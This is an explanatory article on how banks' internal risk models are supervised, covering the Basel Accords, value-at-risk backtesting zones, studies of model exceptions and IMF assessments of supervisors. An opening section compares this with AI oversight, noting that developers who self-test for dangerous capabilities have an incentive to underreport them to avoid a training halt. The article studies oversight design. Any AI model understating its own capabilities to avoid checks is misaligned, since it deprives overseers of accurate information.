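# How Bank Risk Models Are Supervised and Reviewed Internationally, and What This Offers AI Oversight

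## Why regulators let banks measure their own risk (1974 to 1995)

With a supervisor's permission, large banks in most major economies can use their own statistical models, called internal models, to calculate part of the capital the law requires them to have. Regulators agreed to this in the mid-1990s for losses on traded securities and currencies, and later extended it to ordinary lending. Banks without permission use a standardised approach, in which the rules fix the weights or formulas.

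The system has three layers. The bank builds and runs the model and reports the result. A national supervisor, usually the central bank or a separate agency, decides whether the bank may use the model, challenges it and can withdraw permission. The third layer consists of three international bodies, which do not approve individual banks' models. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, writes the common standards and checks whether its members' rules match them. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 governments set up in 2009, brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, and its members review one another's policies. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), the only one of the three based on a treaty, has about 190 member countries. It lends to governments in difficulty and examines its members' economies and financial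 systems, including how well they supervise banks.

Writers on AI governance look at this system because something like its first two layers already exists for AI. Developers test their own models for dangerous abilities, and national AI institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, retest some of those models. Some proposals would add an international body to decide whether a model has reached a capability trigger, a stated level of capability that sets off an agreed duty, such as a halt in training. A developer that reports a lower capability avoids the halt, much as a bank that reports a lower risk needs less capital. Banking regulators have dealt with this incentive to underreport for thirty years.

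### Bank capital and the reason for a minimum

Suppose a bank has assets of 100, mostly loans, funded by 95 from depositors and 5 from shareholders. The 5 is the bank's capital. Capital is a form of funding that absorbs losses, not an asset, so Farag, Harland and Nixon (2013) warn against the common phrase that banks "hold" capital or set it aside. If borrowers fail to repay 3, the shareholders' stake shrinks to 2 and the depositors lose nothing. If borrowers fail to repay 6, the bank's assets fall to 94, which is less than the 95 it owes depositors.

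*Bank Capital Regulation in Contemporary Banking Theory* (Santos, 2000) sets out the two usual arguments for regulating banks, though not all economists agree that banks need it. The first argument concerns bank runs. A bank lends for years but promises depositors their money on demand, so even a sound bank can fail if enough of them withdraw at once, and one run can start others. Governments can stop runs by insuring deposits, but insured depositors have little reason to care what the bank does with their money. The second argument is that most depositors are too small and poorly informed to monitor a bank's managers, so a regulator does it for them.

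Deposit insurance can also give a bank's shareholders a reason to gamble. The economist Robert Merton showed in 1977, as Santos recounts, that it works like a put option, a right to sell the bank's assets to the insurer at a fixed price. If the bank above has all its deposits insured and its assets are safe and stay at 100, the shareholders have 5. If the managers swap those assets for ones equally likely to be worth 110 or 90, the shareholders end up with 15 or nothing, an average of 7.5, and in the bad case the insurer pays the missing 5. The new assets are worth no more on average than the old ones, so the shareholders' gain of 2.5 is the insurer's expected loss. With capital of 15 and deposits of 85, the same gamble leaves the shareholders with 25 or 5, which averages to the 15 they started with. Enough capital removes the reason to gamble, which is much of the case for a legal minimum.

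### The Basel Committee and the 1988 Accord

In 1974 the West German bank Bankhaus Herstatt collapsed, seriously disrupting the currency markets. Franklin National Bank in the United States failed the same year. According to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a Basel institution owned by central banks, the two failures showed how poorly countries supervised their banks' international business. At the end of the year the central bank governors of the Group of Ten (G10), the main industrial countries, created the Basel Committee, which first met in February 1975.

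Capital became the Basel Committee's main subject in the 1980s. By its own account, the Latin American debt crisis sharpened its members' fear that the big international banks' capital ratios were falling as their risks grew. A country that required more capital than others also put its own banks at a competitive disadvantage, so each had a reason to want a common minimum.

The Basel Committee could not impose its standards on banks. Under its *Charter*, it has no formal supranational authority and its decisions have no legal force. It decides by consensus, and its members, now 45 institutions from 28 jurisdictions, commit to putting its standards into domestic law. A bank is bound only by the rules of the countries where it operates, which may be stricter than the Basel minimum.

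The first of these capital standards was the 1988 Accord, which the Committee published as the Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988). It works by giving each asset a weight for its riskiness. The sum of the weighted amounts is the bank's risk-weighted assets (RWA), and the capital ratio is

capital ratio = capital ÷ RWA.

International banks had to reach 8% by the end of 1992. At least half of the capital had to be shareholders' equity and published reserves, which the Accord calls tier 1. The rest could include weaker forms, such as some long-term debt that ranks behind other creditors' claims. The five weights were 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100%. National authorities could use the 10% weight for a few public-sector claims. The other four appear in this invented balance sheet, where "OECD" refers to the group of mostly rich countries that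 the Accord treated as safer borrowers.

| Asset | Amount | Weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds of an OECD government | 10 | 0% | 0 |
| Loans to OECD banks | 20 | 20% | 4 |
| Home mortgages | 30 | 50% | 15 |
| Loans to companies | 40 | 100% | 40 |
| Total | 100 | | 59 |

With capital of 5, the bank's ratio is 5 ÷ 59, or 8.5%, just above the 8% minimum. If it loses 3 on its company loans, capital falls to 2, RWA to 56 and the ratio to 3.6%. The depositors are still safe, but the bank has broken the rule. To get back to the minimum, it must raise about 2.5 of new capital or cut its RWA to 25.

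*Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, 1999) reviewed the Accord's first decade for the Committee, by which time about 100 countries had adopted it. The average capital ratio at major G10 banks rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. It is hard to say how much of that rise the Accord caused, because investors were pressing banks for more capital in the same years, and a common measure made it easier for them to do so. Expectations have kept rising since. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* puts the appropriate level of tier 1 requirements across the UK banking system at around 13% of risk-weighted assets, compared with 4% in 1988.

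### What the fixed weights missed

The Committee deliberately used few weights and conceded that they involved "broad-brush judgements". The broadest was to give every loan to a private company a 100% weight, whether the borrower was well established or close to default.

Suppose a bank makes two company loans of 100 each, one to a borrower rated BBB, the lowest investment-grade band, and one to a borrower rated BB, the band below. The BBB borrower pays 1 a year above the bank's funding cost, and defaults on such loans cost 0.2 a year on average. The BB borrower pays 3 above the funding cost, and defaults cost 1. Both loans have the same risk weight, so each needs 8 of capital. After default losses, the bank earns 0.8 a year on the BBB loan, a 10% return on that capital, and 2 on the BB loan, a 25% return. A bank that replaces the BBB loan with the BB loan is more likely to fail, but it reports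 a higher profit and the same capital ratio.

Jackson and colleagues call this cherry-picking, the oldest way to exploit the gap between a bank's real risk and its regulatory measure. They also describe newer methods. In one, a bank sold good loans worth 100 to a separate company funded by investors, but promised to cover the first 4 of losses itself. Its capital requirement fell from 8 to 4, even though it still bore nearly all the losses anyone expected on those loans. By March 1998 the ten largest US banking groups had more than $200 billion of such non-mortgage deals outstanding, equal on average to over a quarter of their risk-weighted loans. The risk weights also changed sharply with a loan's maturity. For a bank outside the OECD group, an 11-month loan carried a weight of 20% and a 13-month loan 100%. Lending to those countries was more concentrated at short maturities than lending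 to equally rated countries inside the group.

It is less clear whether banks shifted towards riskier company loans. Bank data did not show how risky the loans within a weight band were, so researchers had to infer risk from share prices, and Jackson and colleagues found no reliable evidence either way. Theorists also disagreed. In some models a flat requirement pushes banks towards risk, while in others holding more capital makes risk-taking less attractive, as in the deposit-insurance example above. Banks clearly had an incentive to exploit the weights, and there is good evidence that they did so through securitisation but little that they did so by cherry-picking riskier loans.

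### The case for the banks' own models, and the conflict of interest

The Accord dealt mainly with credit risk, the risk that borrowers do not repay. In April 1993 the Committee proposed adding charges for market risk, the risk of losses when market prices move, and again wrote a standard formula. The banks objected that the formula gave no credit for accurate measurement and too little for diversification, and that it would make them measure the same risk twice. The Committee summarised these objections in its *Proposal to issue a Supplement to the Basle Capital Accord* (1995). The big trading banks already ran models every day. These typically produced a value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should, with a set probability, not exceed over a set period.

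There were serious arguments for letting banks measure their own risk. A bank knows its positions in far more detail than any supervisor does, and it can afford the specialists and computers to analyse them. Tying capital requirements to measured risk also removes the incentive for cherry-picking, because riskier positions then require more capital. A rule that ignored good models would give banks less reason to build them.

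The Basel Committee tested the idea in the second half of 1994. Its paper *An internal model-based approach to market risk capital requirements* (1995) describes how fifteen banks ran an identical portfolio of about 350 positions through their own models, using the same date, ten-day period and 99% probability. The raw results were "quite disparate". After the Committee's task force allowed for misread positions and differing treatments of options, slightly over half of the results were reasonably close together, but the rest were still widely scattered. Some banks had estimated price swings from a few months of history and others from several years. Some added up their risks in currencies, interest rates and shares, while others assumed that these would partly offset each other.

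The Committee found this "sufficiently reassuring" to go ahead, which was a generous reading. No capital depended on the answers in 1994, so the banks had no obvious reason to skew them. The answers differed because the banks used different but defensible methods, and the spread was a fair measure of how much room a bank would have to influence its answer once capital depended on it.

A bank that builds a model to control its own traders wants the risk figure to be right. If its capital requirement also depends on that figure, the bank has a conflict of interest, because it also wants the figure to be low. Capital costs more than deposits and, as the gambling example showed, holding little of it can be profitable. Under the 1995 proposal, the requirement would normally be at least three times the average modelled figure. If one choice of price history gives 10 and another gives 8, the second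 saves the bank 6 of capital, and the bank can choose it without lying. The Basel Committee recognised this danger and wrote that the use of models must not introduce "a bias in favour of less rigorous assumptions".

Regulators could avoid the conflict by not relying on the bank's model. The US Federal Reserve's *Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (1995) asked for comments on a scheme in which a bank would name the amount of capital it committed to its trading. If its losses over the next three or six months exceeded that amount, it would pay a fine or face a higher capital requirement or limits on its trading. A bank would then raise its commitment until one more unit of capital cost as much as it saved in expected penalties. The regulator could make banks more cautious by raising the penalty, without having to judge their models. But a bank close to insolvency has little to fear from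 a fine it may not survive to pay, and regulators would want to waive penalties in a market crash, which would weaken the threat. Regulators never adopted the scheme.

The Committee proposed to let banks use their own models but to fix the main settings, including the 99% probability, the ten-day period and at least a year of price history. It would also scale up the result, because past prices are a poor guide to extreme markets. Bankers were pleased. Anthony Cluff of the Bankers Roundtable, an industry group, called the proposal "a great step forward" in American Banker's *Basel Committee Drops Formula Approach to Weighing Market Risk*. Banks would make the remaining choices under the oversight of national supervisors, who could demand changes, raise the capital requirement or, in an extreme case, refuse the model. Supervisors therefore had to be able to tell an accurate model from one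 that understated risk, but the Federal Reserve had already warned that comparing a model's figures with later losses would often fail to expose even a large understatement.

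## The 1996 market-risk rules and the traffic-light test

In January 1996 the Basel Committee turned its proposal into a standard, the *Amendment to the capital accord to incorporate market risks*, which bankers call the Market Risk Amendment. Supervisors in the G10 countries had to apply it by the end of 1997. The amendment let a bank base its capital requirement for market risk on its own VaR figures, and tied that requirement to how well the figures had matched the bank's trading results.

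A bank that reports a one-day VaR of $10 million at 99% expects to lose more than $10 million on one trading day in 100. VaR does not measure how much more. Many banks estimate VaR by calculating what their current positions would have gained or lost on each day of the past year or longer. With 500 days of history, the VaR is roughly the fifth-largest loss.

The capital formula kept the settings proposed in 1995 (ten days, 99% and at least a year of price history):

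requirement = the higher of (a) yesterday's VaR and (b) the multiplier × average VaR over the past 60 business days.

The multiplier is at least 3, so yesterday's figure matters only when a bank's risk has suddenly more than tripled. Banks could convert a one-day VaR to a ten-day VaR by multiplying it by the square root of ten, about 3.16. This is correct if daily price movements are independent and equally volatile. To combine market risk with credit risk, the bank multiplies the market-risk requirement by 12.5, the inverse of 8%, and adds the result to its RWA.

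Banks objected to the multiplier, and some argued that their models were too precise to need one. The Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) replies that capital has to cover losses that build up over a long bad period, and that the models have known weaknesses. Extreme price movements are more common than the usual statistical assumptions imply, volatility can suddenly depart from its past level, and models only approximate the value of complicated positions such as options. These are good reasons for a multiplier, but the *Overview* gives no calculation to show why it should be 3.

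The banks won a concession on diversification. The 1995 proposal would have required them to add up their separate VaRs for currencies, interest rates, shares and commodities. The final rules let them assume that losses in one category would partly offset gains in another, if the supervisor was satisfied with their method. This gave banks more freedom in an area where their methods had already differed widely in the Basel Committee's 1994 trial. The Committee's *Press Release on Market Risk* (December 1996) reported estimates, based on the real portfolios of several major banks, that internal models would generally require less capital than the standardised approach, even with a multiplier of 3.

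### Conditions for using a model

The main conditions for a supervisor's approval have changed little since the 1990s and appear in the current Basel text, which the legal database Better Regulation reproduces, and in the European Union's 2006 rules, *Annex V Use of internal models to calculate capital requirements*:

- The bank's risk management system is conceptually sound, and the bank runs it with integrity.
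- The bank has enough staff who can use complex models, in risk control and audit as well as on the trading floor.
- The model has a record of reasonable accuracy.
- A risk control unit that is independent of the traders, and reports directly to senior management, designs and runs the system.
- The bank uses the model in its daily risk management and in its reports to senior management.

The last condition addresses the conflict of interest. A bank that wants a low VaR for its capital requirement must also use that low figure to manage its traders, and so risks losses it did not intend. The independence condition is weaker than it looks because it separates the risk control unit from the traders, but under the later EU text on Better Regulation (2019) the same unit designs and validates the model.

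The 1996 rules also limited a bank's ability to choose whichever method gave the lower capital requirement. Once a bank had adopted a model for a category of risk, it could return to the standardised approach only in exceptional circumstances. Supervisors could also ask a bank to run a test portfolio through its model, as the Committee had done in 1994.

### Counting exceptions

The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sets out the check on the model's accuracy:

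1. At the close of each trading day, the bank calculates a one-day 99% VaR for the positions it holds.
2. A day later, it records its trading profit or loss.
3. If it lost more than the VaR, the day is an exception.
4. Every quarter, it counts the exceptions over the past twelve months, about 250 trading days, and the supervisor uses the count to set the multiplier.

An accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions a year on average. The capital requirement uses a ten-day VaR, but the test uses a one-day VaR because a large bank's positions change so much in ten days that a ten-day comparison would mean little.

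Even over one day, there are two ways to measure profit or loss. The hypothetical figure is what the bank would have made or lost if it had kept the previous evening's positions unchanged, which is what the model is designed to predict. The actual figure also includes the results of trading during the day and, often, customer fees. Steady fee income can offset a loss that would otherwise have counted as an exception, and trading during the day can cause an exception unrelated to the model. The Committee urged banks to develop tests using both figures but let national supervisors decide which to emphasise.

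### How the Committee drew the zones

If a model is accurate and each day is independent of the others, the number of exceptions follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of tosses of a very biased coin. The chance of exactly k exceptions in 250 days is

P(k) = [250! ÷ (k! × (250 − k)!)] × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k).

The chance of no exceptions is therefore 0.99^250, or 8.1%, and the chance of exactly one is 250 × 0.01 × 0.99^249, or 20.5%. The last column of the Committee's table gives the running total of these chances. The yellow zone begins at the first count where the running total reaches 95%, and the red zone begins where it reaches 99.99%.

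| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Increase in multiplier | Chance that an accurate model has this many or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 0 | 89.22% (for 4) |
| Yellow | 5 | 0.40 | 95.88% |
| Yellow | 6 | 0.50 | 98.63% |
| Yellow | 7 | 0.65 | 99.60% |
| Yellow | 8 | 0.75 | 99.89% |
| Yellow | 9 | 0.85 | 99.97% |
| Red | 10 or more | 1.00 | 99.99% (for 10) |

The Committee chose the increases to bring a faulty model's capital requirement roughly to the level an accurate model would produce. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the VaR covers only 98% of days. If trading results follow a normal distribution, the 99% loss is about 1.14 times the 98% loss, so a multiplier of 3 should rise to about 3.4. The same table is in the Basel Committee's *Application guidance* (2019), which was still part of the Basel rulebook in August 2026.

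The Committee rejected a single pass mark because no number of exceptions separates good models from bad ones reliably. Its error rates show the problem:

| Share of days the VaR really covers | Chance of 4 or fewer exceptions | Chance of 9 or fewer exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89.2% | 99.97% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 97.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 77.9% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.5% |

If five exceptions meant failure, 10.8% of accurate models would fail each year. Over ten separate years, an accurate model would have a 68% chance of failing at least once. The same threshold would pass 12.8% of models that cover only 97% of days and 43.9% of those that cover 98%. If failure took ten exceptions, accurate models would almost never fail, but more than three-quarters of the 97% models would pass. Those models seriously understate risk. Under a normal distribution, their VaR would have to rise by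 nearly 25% to cover 99% of days.

### A bank with seven exceptions

Suppose a bank's one-day VaR has averaged $10 million over the past 60 days. Its ten-day VaR is $31.6 million, and with a multiplier of 3 it needs $94.9 million of capital for market risk. If it has had seven exceptions in the past year, the multiplier rises to 3.65 and the requirement to $115.4 million. Its market-risk-weighted assets rise from about $1.19 billion to $1.44 billion.

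Based on the Committee's probabilities, such penalties do not quite remove the gain from a low VaR. Under a normal distribution, a model that covers 97% of days gives a VaR about 19% too low. If supervisors always applied the increases in the table, a bank using this model would have an average multiplier of about 3.63, compared with 3.05 for a bank with an accurate model, but its average capital requirement would still be about 4% lower. A bank with a worse model would save more, because the increase is capped at 1. The formula alone therefore could not make accurate reporting the choice with the lowest capital requirement, and the system also relied on supervisors' power to investigate a model, demand repairs and withdraw permission to use it.

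### The burden of proof

In the yellow zone (five to nine exceptions), the multiplier goes up unless the bank can show that its model is sound. Putting the burden of proof on the bank was sensible because the bank knows far more about the model than the supervisor does, and an inaccurate model is generally more likely than an accurate one to produce that many exceptions.

The bank can make its case by explaining each exception and by testing the model separately on each part of its trading. The Basel Committee told supervisors to look at the cause of the exceptions. The increase should apply if the bank had misreported its positions or miscalculated volatility, or if its model was less precise than other banks' models. The supervisor could waive the increase if markets had moved more than anyone expected, because the Committee did not want to punish bad luck. Losses from trading during the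 day did not prove that the model was faulty, but supervisors should still consider an increase.

These categories are hard to distinguish in practice. If a bank's model underestimates volatility, markets will often move more than the model predicted, and the bank can describe nearly any exception as an unexpected market movement. The supervisor has to judge whether the bank should have expected the movement, and cannot determine this from the number of exceptions.

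In the red zone, the supervisor should automatically add 1 to the multiplier, investigate, and make the bank start improving the model at once. The only alternative the Committee allowed was for a regime shift, its term for a sudden change in volatility and the relationships between markets. Such a change can make an accurate model produce many exceptions in a few days. Because they share a cause, ten of these exceptions are weaker evidence of a bad model than ten separate failures. The supervisor might then only require the bank to update its model quickly, but the Committee wanted this to happen "only under the most extraordinary circumstances".

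### Few exceptions, close together

Researchers could study the banks' real figures only after supervisors had collected some years of them. In *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001) used confidential daily records from six large US banks, mostly for January 1998 to March 2000. The banks had 16 exceptions in total, while accurate models would have produced about 36. At four of the six banks, the average VaR ranged from 1.6 to more than 3 times the loss it was meant to estimate.

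Fourteen of the 16 exceptions fell between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large US hedge fund nearly collapsed. At one bank, losses on three exception days exceeded the VaR by an average of almost six standard deviations of its daily results. The traffic-light test counts exceptions regardless of size, so a loss one dollar over the VaR counts the same as a loss of five times the VaR. However, the Committee told supervisors to be more concerned about larger exceptions, and regulators later based the capital formula on expected shortfall, an average of the losses in the tail.

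The count also ignores timing within the year, although exceptions that come together are a sign that the model reacts too slowly when markets become volatile. A bank can survive seven scattered bad days more easily than seven in a fortnight. Statisticians responded with more demanding tests. One by Paul Kupiec (1995) asks how much better the observed rate of exceptions explains the results than the intended 1% does. For x exceptions in n days, the statistic is

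LR = 2 × ln[L(x ÷ n) ÷ L(0.01)], where L(q) = q^x × (1 − q)^(n − x).

If a model is accurate, Kupiec's test statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Over 250 days, six exceptions give 3.6 and seven give 5.5, so seven are enough to reject the model. Unlike the traffic-light test, Kupiec's test can also reject a model for having too few exceptions. Berkowitz and O'Brien used it to reject the VaR model of a bank with one exception in 746 days.

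Peter Christoffersen (1998) introduced a test of timing. If a model is accurate, the chance of an exception is 1% whether or not there was one the day before. His test compares the rate of exceptions on days that follow an exception with the rate on all other days. He added its statistic to Kupiec's to test the number and timing of exceptions together. One bank in the US sample had six exceptions in 581 days, almost exactly the intended rate, so it passed Kupiec's test. But it failed the timing test because its exceptions came on consecutive days too often.

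Berkowitz and O'Brien point out that tests of the exception rate often miss inaccurate models when there are few exceptions. Their timing test also checked only for exceptions on consecutive days, so another bank passed even though all three of its exceptions fell between August and October 1998.

Berkowitz and O'Brien also compared the banks' models with a much simpler one, which forecast each bank's volatility from its own recent profits and losses, without using information about its positions. The simple model generally gave a lower VaR, had exceptions on about 1% of days, and had excess losses of similar size. During the 1998 turmoil, its VaR rose by 80 to 250% at four banks, while the banks' own figures changed by between −20% and +30%. This was partly because the rules required at least a year of price history, which kept banks from reacting quickly.

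### Why banks had so few exceptions

Canadian banks' VaR estimates were even more cautious. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, found only two exceptions in 7,354 trading days at the country's six largest banks, when a 99% VaR should have produced about 74. They estimated that the banks overstated their risk by 19 to 79%, and attributed this to extreme caution and to adding up the VaRs of separate businesses without allowing enough for diversification.

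Regulators had feared that banks would understate VaR, and overstating it increases the capital a bank must hold. One possible reason banks still overstated it is that a bank with too many exceptions faces a higher multiplier and an investigation, while a bank with none faces neither. Simone Manganelli of the European Central Bank stressed this asymmetry in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"* (2001). Berkowitz and O'Brien found that the banks with less modelling experience had the most conservative VaRs, as one would expect if they were guarding against their own mistakes.

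A less flattering explanation is that many banks were running an easier test. Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2011), in *The Pernicious Effects of Contaminated Data in Risk Management*, read the annual reports of the world's 200 largest commercial banks for 2005 to 2008. Fewer than 6% said they tested their models on profits and losses that excluded both fees and intraday trading. Those banks averaged 6.12 exceptions a year, compared with 2.14 at banks that included both. The banks with clean data were generally larger, but they still had about 1.7 more exceptions a year after Frésard and colleagues adjusted for size, trading activity and other differences.

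The Spanish bank La Caixa published its test results on both kinds of data. In 2007 it had eight exceptions on clean data, enough to raise its capital multiplier by 0.75, but three on data that included fees and intraday trading, which meant no increase. In 2008, when its intraday trading was more volatile, it had five exceptions on clean data and nine on the other data. The choice of data could move a bank between zones without any change in its model. In 2006, US regulators proposed excluding fees from the test. Leading banks agreed that this made more sense but complained of the burden. The exclusion took effect in 2013.

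### The crisis of 2007 to 2009 and the relief of 2020

*An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) studied five large US banks, which had almost no exceptions before June 2007. During the crisis, three of them had exceptions on 2.7 to 4% of days, or about 7 to 10 a year. The other two had them on 5% and 10% of days, and their average VaR was no more than 30% of the loss it should have estimated. The banks used about three years of market history on average and updated it with a lag of about a month, so data from calm years kept their VaR low long after the crisis began.

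In the third quarter of 2007 the Swiss bank UBS reported 16 exceptions, its first since 1998, according to *Risk* magazine's "VAR exceptions reflect volatile season". Credit Suisse reported seven. Both used a 99% VaR, which should produce fewer than one exception a quarter. Bear Stearns had ten, Goldman Sachs five and Lehman Brothers three, but these US firms published a 95% VaR, for which about three a quarter is normal. Lehman, which went bankrupt a year later, therefore had about as many exceptions as an accurate model would produce. *Risk*'s later article "Exceptions to the rule" concluded that exceptions could not predict which banks would fail. They were not designed to, since a bank can fail from bad loans or a lack of cash while its trading model works well.

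*Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis* (Jorion, 2009) reports that the UBS model had 29 exceptions in 2007, when two or three would have been normal. The bank had treated top-rated securities backed by pools of risky debt like ordinary top-rated company bonds, and it lost $19 billion on mortgage-backed securities that year. The backtest revealed the fault only after the losses had begun, and the Committee's table gives the same increase for 29 exceptions as for ten. In *The risk of value-at-risk*, a survey for the same magazine, Campbell found that exceptions at leading banks rose again in 2008.

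In March 2020, when Covid-19 caused markets to crash, supervisors used the idea of a regime shift. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority let banks offset the extra capital required for new exceptions by reducing another part of their market-risk requirement. In June the European Union changed its law to let supervisors disregard exceptions in 2020 and 2021 that did not result from defects in the model.

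There was a good case for relief, because higher multipliers would have raised capital requirements at many banks at once, in the middle of a crash, for losses that had a common cause. But a slow model does the most damage in a sudden crash, and an automatic penalty deters banks less if they expect supervisors to waive it then. The Federal Reserve had seen the same weakness in 1995 in its own plan to fine banks for unexpected losses. A bank has more reason to hope for relief when its model fails along with everyone else's than when it fails alone.

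## IMF assessments of bank supervisors, from 1999

The 1996 rules depended on national supervisors being able to recognise a bad model and willing to act on it, but no international body regularly checked whether they were. In the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998, banks in Thailand, Indonesia and South Korea failed after years of weak supervision. The IMF's regular reviews of its members had concentrated on budgets and exchange rates and largely missed the danger. In 1999 the IMF and the World Bank started the Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP) to examine countries' financial systems, including their supervisors. By 2021 it had covered 157 members, according to an IMF review.

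### How an assessment works

An FSAP covers the financial sector's resilience to shocks, the quality of its regulation and supervision, and the country's ability to manage a crisis. The IMF's *Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP)* explains that the IMF conducts these assessments alone in advanced economies and with the World Bank elsewhere. The World Bank adds a study of financial development.

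Before the visit, the supervisor normally assesses itself against the international standard. The assessors then read laws and supervisory files and interview supervisors, banks and auditors. At the end of the last visit, the team gives the authorities a confidential list of recommendations. Its main report goes to the IMF's Executive Board, which represents the member governments, and separate reports may cover particular standards in detail. The assessors of Swiss banking supervision visited for three weeks in October and November 2024, and the IMF published their report a year later.

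Participation was voluntary until 2010, when the Board made stability assessments compulsory for 25 jurisdictions with systemically important financial sectors. The list grew to 29 in 2013 and 47 in 2021, according to the IMF's *Mandatory Financial Stability Assessments under the FSAP*. Thirty-two of the 47 must have an assessment every five years, and the other 15 every ten. The FSB's *Leading by Example* notes that the 32 include every FSB member jurisdiction except Argentina and South Africa.

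The compulsory part does not require a graded assessment of bank supervision, so a country can meet its obligation for a decade without one. The United States completed an FSAP in 2020, but its latest graded assessment against the banking standard was in 2015, according to the FSB's *Participation in the Financial Sector Assessment Program*.

### The Basel Core Principles

The banking standard is the Basel Core Principles (BCP), the Basel Committee's minimum standards for how any country supervises its banks. The Committee issued them in 1997 and revised them in 2006, 2012 and 2024. Of the current 29 principles, the first 13 cover the supervisor's powers and methods, and the other 16 cover the rules for banks.

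Each principle has essential criteria, which apply to every country, and some have additional criteria for more advanced financial systems. A country can choose to be graded on both. The 2024 revision, the first comprehensive one since 2012 according to Melo, Seal and Salomao (2024), in *2024 Revised Basel Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision*, raised the standard in places. For example, it made all the additional criteria on risk management essential. Assessors give each principle one of four grades:

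- **Compliant:** the country meets the essential criteria without significant deficiencies.
- **Largely compliant:** there are only minor shortcomings, and the authorities are able and willing to fix them.
- **Materially non-compliant:** there are severe shortcomings, even if the formal rules exist, or supervision has clearly not been effective.
- **Non-compliant:** the country has not substantively implemented the principle.

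The Committee kept the third grade in 2024 because of its "strong signalling effect", as the BIS text of the principles puts it.

Several principles bear on internal models. Principle 1 covers a supervisor's legal powers, Principle 2 its independence and resources, and Principle 11 its use of corrective measures and penalties. Principle 16, on capital, deals with models directly. Under its fifth essential criterion, a bank needs the supervisor's approval to use its own risk estimates for capital, and:

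1. The estimates must meet rigorous qualifying standards.
2. The bank needs approval to change its models materially or stop using them.
3. The supervisor must be able to judge whether the estimates reasonably reflect the bank's risks.
4. The supervisor must be able to attach conditions to its approval.
5. The supervisor must be able to revoke the approval if the bank stops meeting the standards or conditions.

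These criteria test the supervisor's powers and competence. They do not require the IMF's assessors to find out whether any particular model is accurate.

### Switzerland in 2025

Switzerland is a good test because it had two of the world's most important banks, UBS and Credit Suisse, until Credit Suisse nearly collapsed in March 2023 and UBS took it over. Seal and O'Doherty (2025), in *Switzerland Financial Sector Assessment Program Detailed Assessment of Observance*, graded the Swiss supervisor, FINMA, against the 2024 principles. At the time, five banks used internal models for market risk. For loans, six banks used the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, in which a bank's own estimates of default risk go into a formula set by regulators. One of the six used the advanced version, and the other five used a simpler one.

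The assessment was favourable on models. A committee inside FINMA reviews the design of each model and any changes to it. The assessors read banks' applications and FINMA's reviews of them, and found that the reviews were "thorough in their analysis and included conditional approvals where appropriate". These documents are better evidence than the rules alone, because they show how FINMA handled real applications.

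But FINMA's committee assesses a model's design, while a private audit firm typically checks how the bank has implemented it. Seal and O'Doherty criticised FINMA's general reliance on these firms, one of which audited all the largest banks. They found that the audits check compliance but cannot address management failures or replace supervisors' own inspections. FINMA could therefore approve a well-designed model and depend on the bank's auditor to notice if the bank ran it badly.

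The assessment also gives little detail on withdrawing approval. It notes that banks must meet the conditions for IRB at all times, but the revocation power it describes is for taking away a bank's licence, which a supervisor would be unlikely to do over one faulty model. The passage on Principle 16's model criterion is about one page long, in a report of more than 280 pages. It gives no backtesting results and does not compare the banks' risk estimates with one another or with later losses.

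Switzerland was compliant with 11 of the 29 principles, largely compliant with 10 and materially non-compliant with 8. The eight included those on powers, independence and resources, corrective measures, risk management and capital. The low grade for capital reflected Swiss rules that let a parent bank fund its stakes in subsidiaries partly with debt, and had little to do with models. An accounting concession hid the effect at Credit Suisse. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that without the concession, the parent bank's capital ratio would have fallen from 10% at the end of 2019 to 5% in the third quarter of 2022, well below the minimum. The ratio for the whole group still looked strong.

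The assessors' main criticism was that FINMA lacked the legal power to act early. In practice it could use its formal powers only once a bank had broken a rule or was close to failure, and an appeal normally suspended its corrective orders. One large bank contested an extra capital charge in the courts from 2016 to 2024. FINMA won, but the courts made the bank hold the capital only from 2021, five years after the original order. FINMA understood Credit Suisse's weaknesses and repeatedly acted on them, but without enough legal force. Its careful reviews of models achieve much less if a bank can delay the consequences for years.

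The previous graded assessment, in 2014, had already criticised FINMA's weak legal basis for setting risk-management standards. It reported no difficulty in getting banks to respond to FINMA, whereas the 2025 report found ample evidence that banks responded slowly to serious concerns. Seal and O'Doherty concluded that banks' discipline had deteriorated. But the 2014 assessors may have missed the problem, which was easier to see after Credit Suisse had failed.

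### Ireland, Iceland and the missing American assessment

IMF assessments before the 2008 crisis gave poor warning of the bank failures that followed. In its 2006 update on Ireland, the IMF called the outlook for the financial system positive and judged that the system could withstand a fall in house prices, though it noted risks from household debt and property lending. Two years later the Irish government guaranteed its banks' debts, and in 2010 the cost of rescuing them helped force it to borrow from the IMF and the European Union.

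Iceland's case was worse because conditions had much less time to change after the IMF's assessment. In August 2008, IMF staff completed an update which found that the banks' reported figures exceeded the regulatory minimums and that stress tests suggested resilience, though it also described serious vulnerabilities. Iceland's three largest banks, whose assets were several times the country's annual output, collapsed that October.

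The crisis began in the United States, which had never had an FSAP. Participation was voluntary, and the first US assessment finished only in 2010. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office (IEO), which reports to the Board separately from the staff, had already noted in 2006 that some systemically important countries had not volunteered, though it judged the FSAP a clear improvement on earlier surveillance.

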